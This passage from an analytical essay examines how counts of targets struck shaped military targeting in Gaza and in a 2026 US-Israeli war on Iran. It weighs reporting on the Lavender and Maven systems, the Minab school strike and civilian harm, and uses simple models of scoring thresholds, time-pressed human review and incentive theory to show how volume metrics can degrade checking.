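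Elliott doubts that legal review could have kept up. He calculates 36 targets an hour from the army's own early figures and guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at any one time, which would leave each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target. This could be enough to recheck a rocket site that lawyers had already approved, but seems short for a new target in a crowded building. Replying beneath the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and that such review may be impossible in a large war. This is a fair answer on the law, but it means a legal adviser did not necessarily see every target.

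One part of the army's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the artificial intelligence centre in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit. In slides and video obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a system that learned from known militants, ranked other people by their similarity to them and used a threshold. The army later said it did not use software of this kind. He also said that people made the final decisions. The lecture does not show whether analysts checked the results during the war, which is the more important question.

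The claim that legal policy stayed the same is easier to reconcile with the reporting. According to The Jerusalem Post, a senior officer told *The New York Times* that military leaders had changed the rules of engagement because they believed Israel faced a threat to its existence. The legal test, which requires that expected harm not be excessive, may have stayed the same while the army greatly raised the number of deaths it considered acceptable.

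### How well the accounts hold up

The reports of permissive casualty limits have the best support. Three news organisations reported limits of about 15 or 20, and *Country News* notes that the sources for *The New York Times* included more than 25 people who had helped to select or vet targets. The claim that checks were weakened has partial support, since *The Washington Post*'s sources confirm that less evidence was required but also describe reviews that took hours. The claim that the threshold moved depends mainly on B, and the claim that superiors judged the directorate by its output depends on one person.

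The Guardian also published the Lavender accounts, but Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared them with it, so the two articles are not separate investigations. Some of the anonymous people who spoke to The Washington Post may have been the officers who gave those accounts. Cox warns that an unnamed source may lack direct knowledge or have a personal motive. Several of these officers admitted their own part in killing civilians, which makes invention less likely but does not rule out mistakes about dates or about what other units did.

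The officers' dates conflict. +972 Magazine reports that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and then stopped mainly to save bombs. Another officer said the tracking lists expanded to everyone Lavender had marked only after ground troops entered Gaza, in late October. If E. was right, the bombing of junior militants was ending just as the army gave up most of the checks, and Lavender's automatic lists caused fewer deaths than the article implies, though they may have caused a great many if the other officer was right.

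### What the strikes did to Hamas

Some of the targets clearly served the campaign objective. Ynetnews reports that a sensor detected a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops. The target centre located the squad, and an aircraft killed it within six minutes. The army also credited the directorate with helping ground forces to advance against little resistance.

In the totals, such a strike counts the same as an attack on the home of a man one officer called a "garbage target". By late November 2023, the army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants, or at most one for every five of the 15,000 targets struck by 10 November. This ratio shows that the number of targets was a poor guide to Hamas's losses. It is not a success rate, because many targets were tunnels, launchers or buildings, and bodies lay uncounted under rubble.

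Tunnels show how a count can go out of date. Ynetnews reports that the army believed it had destroyed Hamas's tunnel network from the air in 2021, but Hamas had repaired the damaged sections and was using them again in 2023. B. thought the strikes made Israel safer in the short run, but worried that grief in Gaza would help Hamas find recruits for years.

### A metric or permissive rules?

The number of strikes may have a simpler explanation than pressure on targeting units to produce targets. Israel's leaders wanted to hit Hamas, and perhaps Gaza as a whole, extremely hard, and loosened the rules so that the army could do it. On this view, the demand for targets was just how they passed that policy on to the people carrying it out.

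The order of events supports this explanation. The army relaxed the casualty rules on the first afternoon, long before it ran short of targets or approved Lavender's lists. The bombing was also heaviest at the start. Even by the lower of its two early totals, the army struck 537 targets a day in the first five days, against about 410 a day over the next 30. Half of the targets in those five days were what the army called "power targets", which included residential towers and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier operations told +972 Magazine that the attacks were meant to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. One said that staff looked for high-rises where they could link even half a floor to Hamas. The army says that every such attack had a legitimate military target. If the sources are right, these buildings formally qualified as targets, but the army attacked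 them for a political purpose that did not depend on any count.

A quota is not needed to explain the length of Lavender's list either. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, not counting those of Islamic Jihad. Once the army had decided that every fighter was a target, a list of 37,000 was roughly what one would expect. An officer called C. said that the targets never ended because tens of thousands more were always waiting, while B. said that his unit ran out. Both could be right, because a unit might have thousands of names on its list but few that were above the day's threshold, at home and within the casualty limit.

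Permissive rules are a weaker explanation for why the threshold moved. They can explain why an officer was allowed to bomb a junior militant's house, but whether a particular man is a militant does not depend on how many other names the unit has that day. An army that cared only about killing militants would have had no reason to lower the threshold on a slow day unless it had decided to accept more mistakes. The officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking system also described reacting to a fall in attacks, not to new information about those people.

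Commanders who had aircraft waiting and wanted the bombing to continue without a break would have pushed for more names even if nobody had graded the unit on its output. Netanyahu's reported outburst fits that reading, because he asked for a higher number and then said he was not interested in targets.

Policy and casualty rules therefore probably explain most of the volume, especially in the first two weeks. Pressure for output better explains the marginal cases, in which a unit that had run short of names looked further down the list. There is reasonable evidence that this pressure changed whom some units nominated, but only slight evidence that it came from a formal measure of performance.

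### Records that would decide it

Associated Press (2025), drawing on internal company data, found that the army's use of artificial intelligence from Microsoft and OpenAI reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024. The heaviest bombing had come earlier, with some 30,000 munitions used in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7*. Use of these commercial services therefore did not rise and fall with the bombing, though the usage figures exclude the army's own software and may include work unrelated to targeting.

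Politicians have also continued to state their demands as numbers. In August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir said Israel should kill 30 to 40 people in Gaza every night. He was complaining that Netanyahu had reduced the strikes, so his remark is evidence of what one minister wanted, not of the army's orders.

The army's own records from the autumn of 2023 would be far more useful. They could separate the two explanations as follows.

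| Record | Finding that would point to pressure for output | Finding that would point to rules and political aims |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's threshold for each day | It fell when units ran short of names | It changed only when commanders redefined who was a target |
| Length and result of each analyst's check | Checks became shorter and rejections rarer when demand rose | They changed only after new orders about checking |
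| Daily casualty limits and numbers of nominations | Nominations rose while the limits stayed the same | Nominations rose and fell with the limits |
| Reports on the directorate and its officers' appraisals | Superiors rewarded high totals | Totals had no effect on anyone's standing |

The first three would show whether demand changed the targets, and only the appraisals would show whether people gained from a higher count. Investigators would also need to compare days with similar fighting, since a new ground attack could increase both the demand for targets and the number of militants in the open. To learn whether the extra nominations served the war's objective, they would need damage assessments that identified the dead, including people whose scores had been too low until someone lowered the threshold.

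## The 2026 war on Iran: strike counts and war aims

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within the first day. In Gaza, the evidence about counting came mainly from intelligence officers who described what their superiors demanded. There is hardly any such testimony about the war on Iran, but there are many more official numbers. Every few days US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, published a new total of targets struck. Those totals can be compared with what the war was supposed to achieve.

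### Where the targets came from

Israel had attacked Iran for 12 days in June 2025 and expected to do so again. By March 2026 its target bank for Iran had grown by "hundreds of percent", according to ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*. Each team of analysts had its own category of target, such as missile stockpiles or commanders to assassinate.

The military source who described this to ynet explained part of the growth. Iran had moved headquarters, weapons and senior figures after the June war, so analysts had to find them again. Israel had also widened its aims. In June it had taken no interest in Iran's internal security forces, but now it wanted to stop the government from controlling the country. Some of the new targets therefore followed from a new objective, as targeting doctrine prescribes.

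One of the targets was the building where officials were due to vote on Khamenei's successor. The source said Israel bombed it deliberately, the meeting never happened and the appointment was delayed. Khamenei's son Mojtaba still became supreme leader. The strike would count as a success in a list of targets hit, although it only delayed the appointment.

Before the war, Israel's head of military intelligence also used the bank to show American agencies an unprecedented range of targets. The source thought this gave the agencies confidence in what Israel could do. If so, the size of the bank may have influenced the American decision to fight, apart from any use in the fighting.

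American forces used the Maven Smart System. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning to Maven. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes both as decision support, which leaves the choice of targets to people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. Some of the speedup was unrelated to nominating targets. For example, warnings of Iranian threats reached some aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

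### Whose strikes the figures cover

The table covers American strikes only. The daily rates are approximate, because most of the totals are rounded minimums.

| Day of the war | US targets struck so far | Targets per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | more than 1,250 | 250 |
| 4 | more than 2,000 | 375 |
| 10 | more than 5,000 | 500 |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 333 |
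| 29 | more than 11,000 | 313 |
| 33 | more than 12,300 | 325 |
| 38 | more than 13,000 | 140 |

The first total comes from a Pentagon briefing summarised in Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury*. The second comes from a CENTCOM fact sheet reported in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Operation Epic Fury was the American name for the campaign.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, puts the total number of targets at 13,000 by the one-month mark, which is about a week too early. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave 11,000 on 28 March and 13,000 on 6 April. The mistake may come from the 1 April sheet, which listed 12,300 targets next to 13,000 combat flights, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026).

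The first day's total of 1,000 targets, which journalists often cite as proof of what Maven can do, reflects how many researched targets and available weapons the United States had. It is weak evidence of how fast software was finding new targets. The rate fell by about three quarters on the second day, as one would expect if planners had spent weeks preparing the opening strikes. The number of dynamic targets, which emerged during the fighting, is a better guide. The news site LatestLY quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic. That is a little over 100 a day. Caine's figure does not separate the targets that software found first from those that a pilot or an analyst noticed.

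Israel published its figures less regularly. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) combined the figures both militaries had announced by 6 March. Israel had claimed 500 targets on its first day, and Airwars assumed that it kept up that rate, which gives about 2,000 in four days. Adding the American 2,000 brought the estimate for the first 100 hours to around 4,000. For Gaza, Airwars calculated an average of 478 targets a day from the 11,000 that Israel had announced by 1 November 2023. It concluded that the war on Iran had opened at more than twice that pace.

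That conclusion depends on comparing two air forces with one, and the first days of one war with an average over more than three weeks of another. Israel alone struck about as many targets a day in Iran as it had in Gaza. The bombing of Gaza was also heaviest at the start. If the Israeli army's claim that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours in Gaza is right, the combined campaign in Iran was only about a tenth faster. It was still much faster than earlier American campaigns. The US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to declare 3,000 targets, and in 2025 American forces took 52 days to strike about 1,000 in Yemen.

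Airwars also warns against predicting civilian deaths from the number of targets. In Yemen it recorded at least 258 civilians killed, about one for every four targets. In Gaza it recorded more than 6,000 killed in the first month, more than one for every two targets.

### How officials described progress

At a Pentagon briefing on 10 March, officials promised the most intense day of strikes yet, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already said the campaign was "accelerating, not decelerating". The Pentagon's own news service reported that he praised the "wartime speed" of CENTCOM's troops after visiting them (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*).

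The fact sheet of 28 March gave three totals: 11,000 targets struck, 11,000 combat flights, and 150 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed. Targets struck and flights are measures of performance. The vessel count is closer to a measure of effectiveness because destroying Iran's navy was one of the war's aims, but it combines damaged and destroyed vessels. CENTCOM also listed the types of target, from missile factories to "military support infrastructure", but gave no number for each, so readers couldn't tell how many of the 11,000 targets were related to missiles.

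On 11 March President Donald Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to target. By then CENTCOM had struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets, and it went on to strike at least 7,000 more. Either Trump was exaggerating or many of the later targets mattered little, and the strike totals cannot show which.

Officials also estimated how much of Iran's military capacity had been lost. In late March Trump said that 90 per cent of Iran's missiles and launchers were out of action, and in mid-May he said that 82 per cent of its missiles were gone. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that Iran's defence industry had suffered "80 to 90% of attrition". Such percentages are the right kind of measure because they indicate what Iran had left, but these were not reliably accurate.

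### The aims and the results

Lopez lists the official aims as destroying Iran's navy, its offensive missiles and its capacity to make them, and ensuring that Iran never has nuclear weapons. *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026) adds other aims that Trump or his officials stated, including protecting allies and ending Iran's support for armed groups abroad.

| Aim | What officials claimed | What later evidence suggests |
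|---|---|---|
| Destroy the missiles | 90 per cent, then 82 per cent, gone | 1,500–2,500 left in November |
| Destroy missile production | Factories "razed to the ground" | Up to 50 new missiles a month |
| Eliminate the navy | "Totally gone" | Small armed boats remain and sometimes lay mines |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Iran agreed in June not to build one | The agreement collapsed, and about 440 kg of enriched uranium is probably still buried |
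| Protect allies | Strikes in reply to attacks on Kuwait and Bahrain | Iran attacked both countries again in July |
| End support for armed groups | Few updates after the spring | Hezbollah refuses to disarm |

The estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles comes from American officials who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), they called it a low-confidence assessment because missiles in storage are hard to track. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) puts the figure at about half of Iran's pre-war stock.

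These numbers are hard to reconcile with Trump's. If 1,500 to 2,500 is half, Iran began with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 missiles, and losing 82 per cent would have left it with 540 to 900 in May. Six months of production at 50 a month would add 300, bringing the total to 840 to 1,200, even if Iran had fired none. Iran may have dug out missiles that strikes had buried, and the November estimate may be wrong. But the simplest explanation is that the 82 per cent figure was too high. The missing half also includes the missiles Iran launched, so bombing does not account for all of it.

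Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, explains that Iran has kept up production while its largest plants are out of action by using parts it stockpiled before the war and others it buys abroad, often through front companies. In April Hegseth announced that the previous night's strikes had finished destroying Iran's defence industry. He may have been nearly right about the buildings, but in November Iran was still producing missiles at about half the prewar rate. The stockpile will run out, and Croucher expects the outcome to depend on whether the United States can cut off the foreign supplies.

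### The Strait of Hormuz

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Reopening the strait was not an original war aim because it was already open. Iran then closed it to most ships, and *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (Axios, 2026) describes how a war about missiles and nuclear sites had become a fight over the strait by July.

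Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz is an obvious measure of effectiveness for the later part of the war. About 138 ships a day used the strait before February. By 3 December, trackable crossings had fallen to about eight a day, 6 per cent of the earlier level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026).

This count is also misleading, because many ships now switch off the transponders that broadcast their position. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that in early October satellite tracking recorded an average of 0.6 tankers a day, 99 per cent below normal, while another company estimated that crude oil exports through the strait were only about 40 per cent below their prewar level. The export estimate is probably a better measure of trade, but the strait was still dangerous. Tankers moved mostly under naval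 escort or in shuttle arrangements, and they were attacked nine times in the week to 5 October, more than in any other week of the war.

### The list runs out in July

The main campaign stopped in early April. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum meant to end the war and reopen the strait, but on 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. American forces then bombed the area around the strait. They hit about 140 targets in one round on 11 July, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026). *Iran War Update* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), published by the Washington think tank JINSA, counts thirteen consecutive nights of strikes before Trump ordered a pause on 24 July.

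Two days later, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) cited two people who knew Cooper's position. They said he had told the Pentagon and the White House that the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that the designated targets were mostly exhausted. Cooper saw no point in continuing unless Trump wanted to return to major combat.

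O'Connor takes this to mean that the target list for all of Iran was exhausted, but Cooper was referring to the two-week campaign around the strait. Cooper also said that 20 per cent of the targets designated for Epic Fury had not been struck, and suggested attacking them if the larger war resumed. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 per cent, about 3,250 were left. If the 4,000 dynamic targets among them were never on the original list, the number is closer to 2,250.

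Those few thousand targets may have had more military value, on average, than the ones already struck. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) reported in May that most of the targets on a new Pentagon list, including underground sites and mobile missile launchers, would be harder to find and destroy. Striking 80 per cent of the targets on a list therefore does not mean destroying 80 per cent of an enemy's ability to fight.

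The July campaign also shows, within a fortnight, that strikes can do damage without having the intended effect. Cooper reported that Iran had become less able to attack ships, and he had better information than anyone outside the military. Yet only seven commercial ships passed through the strait on 24 July, three on the 25th and seven on the 26th. Shipowners apparently needed more than a reduction in the danger. Maven could reportedly generate thousands of targets a day, but this didn't help, because it could not produce new targets from launchers already destroyed or negotiate terms of passage with Iran.

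A lack of targets was only one reason for the pause. Mediators had asked for time, and Caine had privately warned that the United States was running short of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming ones. Cicurel and colleagues cite an NBC report that American forces were already letting some Iranian missiles and drones through where no US troops were at risk. A count of targets struck does not reflect the interceptor shortage or the attacks let through.

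### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Citing UN and Iranian officials, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. O'Connor's later figure is 156 dead, including 120 children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation, but American officials have confirmed to several news organisations that US forces were involved. O'Connor writes that these news reports cited outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance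 on AI as causes. If the intelligence still showed the old perimeter, it was about ten years out of date, an error similar to that in the databases that still listed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its former address.

Nothing published so far ties the strike to the pace of the campaign or to a demand for more targets. It came on the first day, before planners needed to find new targets, and a building beside a long-established base could have been in the files for years. Volume may still have mattered, because a staff that prepares more than 1,000 targets for a single day has less time to recheck each old entry than one that prepares 100. To test that, investigators would need to know when someone last reviewed the entry for this building, how long the review took, and who received the warnings. They would also need to know what the software did, because "reliance on AI" could mean that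 it proposed the school as a target or only that nobody questioned a location people had entered years before.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks AI that merely copies existing work can produce the same errors faster. The greatest risk, in his view, is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the choice. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so developers don't build them.

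### Feldstein's argument

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued most directly that volume misled the war's leaders. He told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether striking more targets faster leads to victory. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when Iran did not give in. He thinks focusing on the number of targets struck, instead of on what the United States needed to achieve, damaged its chances of a meaningful victory.

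Feldstein also warns that operators will make mistakes because they have very little time to review each target, and that a design flaw can cause a great deal of harm when software does most of the work of combining intelligence.

The briefings fit his main argument, and so does Trump's habit of declaring the war won. But they show only what leaders said in public, and a government at war has reasons to advertise its strikes whatever it believes about them. On 24 July Trump contrasted a "military exit", in which the United States would keep knocking out everything Iran had, with the "smarter strategy" of making a deal. By then, he did not think that destroying targets was the only way to end the war. Showing that the counts misled him earlier would require records of the advice he received in February and March and of how he used it.

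### The case for the campaign

The campaign's defenders can point to real losses. Iran has no conventional navy left, and American and Israeli aircraft flew over the country largely unopposed. Rubio said that Iran could no longer attack with swarms of drones as it had at the start. Iran has lost about half its missiles and half its capacity to replace them. At 50 missiles a month, it would need between two and a half and just over four years to rebuild its old stock, even if it fired none. Lamson (2026) is similarly pessimistic about Iranian industry in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*. Cooper maintains that his forces met their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region.

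On this view, the campaign failed because bombing could not achieve its aims. Bombs could destroy factories, but they could not remove uranium buried under rubble or make Iran's new leaders accept American terms. A month into the war, Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026) similarly distinguished between a military campaign that had largely delivered and a strategic vision that had not. Arquilla (2026) is harsher, arguing in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed yet again and that AI made no difference. If Arquilla is right, a slower campaign with no published totals would have failed too.

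This is a good defence of the people who chose and struck the targets, but a weaker one of the campaign as a whole. Cooper's objective was to "degrade" Iran's power, which almost any successful bombing does. Trump had promised to destroy the missiles and raze the industry, and by that standard the campaign fell well short even on the targets that suited air power best. The defence is also compatible with part of Feldstein's argument, because a government can choose unrealistic aims for its own reasons and then take longer to notice that they are unrealistic when a total that rises every week looks like progress.

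### Publicity and appraisal

The fact sheets and briefings show that American officials publicised their counts, but not that anyone judged a targeting cell by them. No officer has described nomination quotas, rankings of cells or promotions earned through volume in this war. The closest thing to such evidence is Defense Secretary Hegseth's praise for speed. Staff may well have concluded from it that speed would help their careers, but that is a guess.

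There is no direct evidence that pressure for a higher total changed which targets the American or Israeli military chose. Israel's target bank grew partly because Israel adopted broader aims. The American strike rate fell towards the end of the main campaign, even though the longer target list was unfinished and the US could easily have kept the total rising if that had been all that mattered.

Running short of targets along the strait, Cooper recommended in July that the bombing stop, whereas Wesley Clark had responded to a shortage in 1999 by telling his staff to find 2,000. Cooper's advice is the strongest evidence against the idea that officers were simply chasing numbers. He had other reasons for caution, and one commander's private recommendation cannot show how his targeting staff worked in March. But a commander who expected to be judged by the number of targets struck would have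 had strong reason to ask for more.

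## What automation changes when output is counted

Neither the Colombian army's false kills nor the false body counts in Vietnam required software. In Gaza, automated target generators came into heavy use in the same weeks as looser casualty rules and demands for more strikes. These wars therefore don't show what automation alone adds when superiors judge a targeting cell by its output. Simple models can show what effect to expect, and experiments with doctors, cadets and AI programs provide some evidence about whether the models are right.

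People who say that automation makes counting more harmful may mean that it produces more bad nominations, that it makes a larger share of nominations bad, or that it leads people to shape more of their work around the count. Any of these can be true without the others. A cell that nominates 50 targets a year by hand and gets five wrong has an error rate of 10 per cent. If software lets it nominate 5,000 and it gets 250 wrong, the error rate falls to 5 per cent, but 50 times as many bad nominations go forward. Neither figure measures the third effect, which depends partly on whether the cell's commander still asks what the targets are for.

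### A million scores

A hypothetical target generator scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, on how closely they resemble known fighters. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3 for fighters and 0 for everyone else. The generator lists everyone who scores above a threshold.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Others listed | Length of list | Share wrong |
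|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 | 1,309 | 16,309 | 8.0% |
| 2.5 | 20,744 | 6,023 | 26,767 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 25,240 | 22,068 | 47,308 | 46.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 nearly triples the list and multiplies the number of non-fighters on it by about 17. Half the fighters already score above 3, so a lower threshold can at most double the number of fighters found. Non-fighters outnumber fighters by 32 to one, and far more of them score between 2 and 3 than above 3.

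The error rate for the whole list is also lower than the rate among the latest additions. Lowering the score threshold from 2.5 to 2 adds 20,541 names, of which 78 per cent are not fighters. Someone who scores exactly 2 has a 12 per cent chance of being a fighter.

Better software would help. If new sensors raised the fighters' average score to 4, a threshold of 3 would catch 25,240 fighters and only 1,309 other people, an error rate of 5 per cent. But if headquarters insisted on 47,308 names, even a perfect program would have to include 17,308 wrong ones, because there are only 30,000 fighters.

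The program does not require a low threshold. Raising it to 3.5 would cut the list to about 9,500 names, 2 per cent of them wrong. The danger comes from letting people who need a longer list choose the setting, as an officer said his unit did with Lavender when it ran short of names.

Real scores are unlikely to be this tidy. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system whose designers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them heavily. Such errors would fall mostly on one group, many of whose members could score above 3. A stricter threshold would then remove fewer mistakes than the table suggests.

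### Two hundred hours of checking

Human review is supposed to catch these mistakes. Suppose the cell has 20 reviewers working ten-hour shifts, which gives it 720,000 seconds of review time a day, and one nomination in five is wrong, whatever the volume. Suppose also that reviewers never reject a good nomination, and that they catch 90 per cent of bad ones if they have two hours for each nomination, half if they have six minutes, and 5 per cent if they have 20 seconds. These detection rates are invented.

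| Nominations a day | Time for each | Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Share of approvals wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 20 | 2 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 6 minutes | 400 | 200 | 11% |
| 36,000 | 20 seconds | 7,200 | 6,840 | 19% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, but a larger share of approvals is wrong at higher volumes because the same people have less time for each one.

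That result depends on hurried reviewers catching fewer mistakes, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. In 38 of them (about 7 per cent), they dropped a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small for more than a descriptive comparison.

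Automation bias is the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine experiments and none in four others. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who try to get through many tasks quickly. Experiments in which experts did realistic work found much weaker effects or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice. If so, a headquarters that rewards volume could make its experts behave more like those online workers.

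Military training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less of this bias than comparable members of the public. But the survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it cannot show how an officer behaves after approving hundreds of targets.

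Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make reviewers less alert, but it may still be worth having. If it cut the 400 wrong nominations in the middle row to 100, and less alert reviewers caught only a tenth of those, 90 would get through instead of 200.

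In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The accident shows how hard it can be to divide blame between people and machines. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the system displayed it as a fighter jet and the crew trusted the display. The accounts support opposite lessons about trusting machines, but in both the crew had information that should have stopped the attack.

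*Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay about Maven, cites an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. The essay attributes these failures to the speed of the process, but leaders in hiding move often, so a slower process might have missed them too.

The other example is more useful because it compares shifts in the same air operations centre. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe found that British officers reconsidered the risks before approving strikes, while their American counterparts went ahead. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. They also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so the extra deliberation may not fully explain these results.

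### A correct name that does nothing

A correctly identified fighter is not necessarily a useful target. If a campaign aims to stop rocket fire from one district within a month, and 200 of the 30,000 fighters operate the launchers there, a perfect list of all 30,000 contains 149 irrelevant fighters for every relevant one. Reviewers could spend two hours on each name, confirm every identity and still approve all 30,000.

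The outcome would differ if the objective were to destroy the whole armed group, because every fighter would then have some relevance to that objective. It would also differ if the program searched for launchers instead of people who resembled fighters.

### Why effort leaves the unmeasured task

Asking whether a target matters takes time and adds nothing to the day's target count. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why people may stop doing such work even if everyone agrees it is important.

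One of their examples is a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. The contractor puts effort m into the measured task and effort u into the unmeasured one, and the burden of working depends only on the total, m + u. Pay is αx + β, where α is the bonus rate, x is an imperfect measurement of m, and β is a fixed wage. The job's value to the owner is B(m, u), which is zero if u is zero, because a careless renovation is worthless even if it finishes on time.

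With any bonus, the contractor can earn more without extra effort by moving an hour from u to m. The contractor keeps doing this until u is zero, which leaves the job with no value. Without a bonus, the contractor will still do some work, since people are content to work up to a point, and has no reason to object to dividing the time as the owner asks. The fixed wage is therefore better than any bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

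For an analyst, m could be the hours spent producing nominations and u the hours spent checking whether they serve the objective. If the value of a shift is m × u, five hours of each give a value of 25. Without any checking, the value is zero whether the analyst spends ten hours on nominations or 14.

This is an extreme case, because it makes the unmeasured task indispensable and lets the agent swap one kind of effort for the other freely. In a more general version, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus on the measured task is proportional to

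Bₘ − kBᵤ

Bₘ and Bᵤ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour of nominating replaces a full hour of checking, and the checking was worth more, the formula gives no reward or even a penalty. But k can be negative if doing one task makes the other easier. An analyst who assembles a folder by hand may learn how the enemy's supply system works, and so judge relevance better. Rewarding nominations would then do some good, though perhaps less once software assembles the folders.

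Blanken and Lepore's model divides agents into those who pursue success and those who pursue the metric. The same logic can show how automation might turn the first kind into the second. Suppose that an analyst earns one point for each nomination and takes enough pride in careful work to value an hour of checking at five points. Working by hand, the analyst can produce four nominations an hour, so an hour of checking is worth more. With software, the analyst can produce 40 an hour and gives up 40 points by checking instead. Even if the software never made a mistake, the analyst would now spend the day producing nominations, although neither the analyst's character nor the reward for each nomination has changed.

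If the quota is fixed, however, faster software leaves the analyst more time to check targets, unless superiors respond by raising the quota.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to limit the damage. Manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully, and employers can put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong rewards only in the first. Automation could create this division by leaving nomination to software and checking to people. The benefit would disappear if superiors judged the checkers by how many nominations they cleared. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that incentive structures are already undermining human oversight that is formally in place.

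Hoecherl's *The Evil Genie* gives a military example of people improving a number at the expense of what it stands for. The US Air Force calculates a readiness rating by dividing a unit's personnel by its authorised posts, so a unit with 80 people and 100 posts scores 80 per cent. Abolishing 20 posts raises the score to 100 per cent without adding anyone. Hoecherl, an Air Force officer, was in a group assigned to improve readiness, and he saw highly educated colleagues recommend blocking any new posts so that the ratings could recover.

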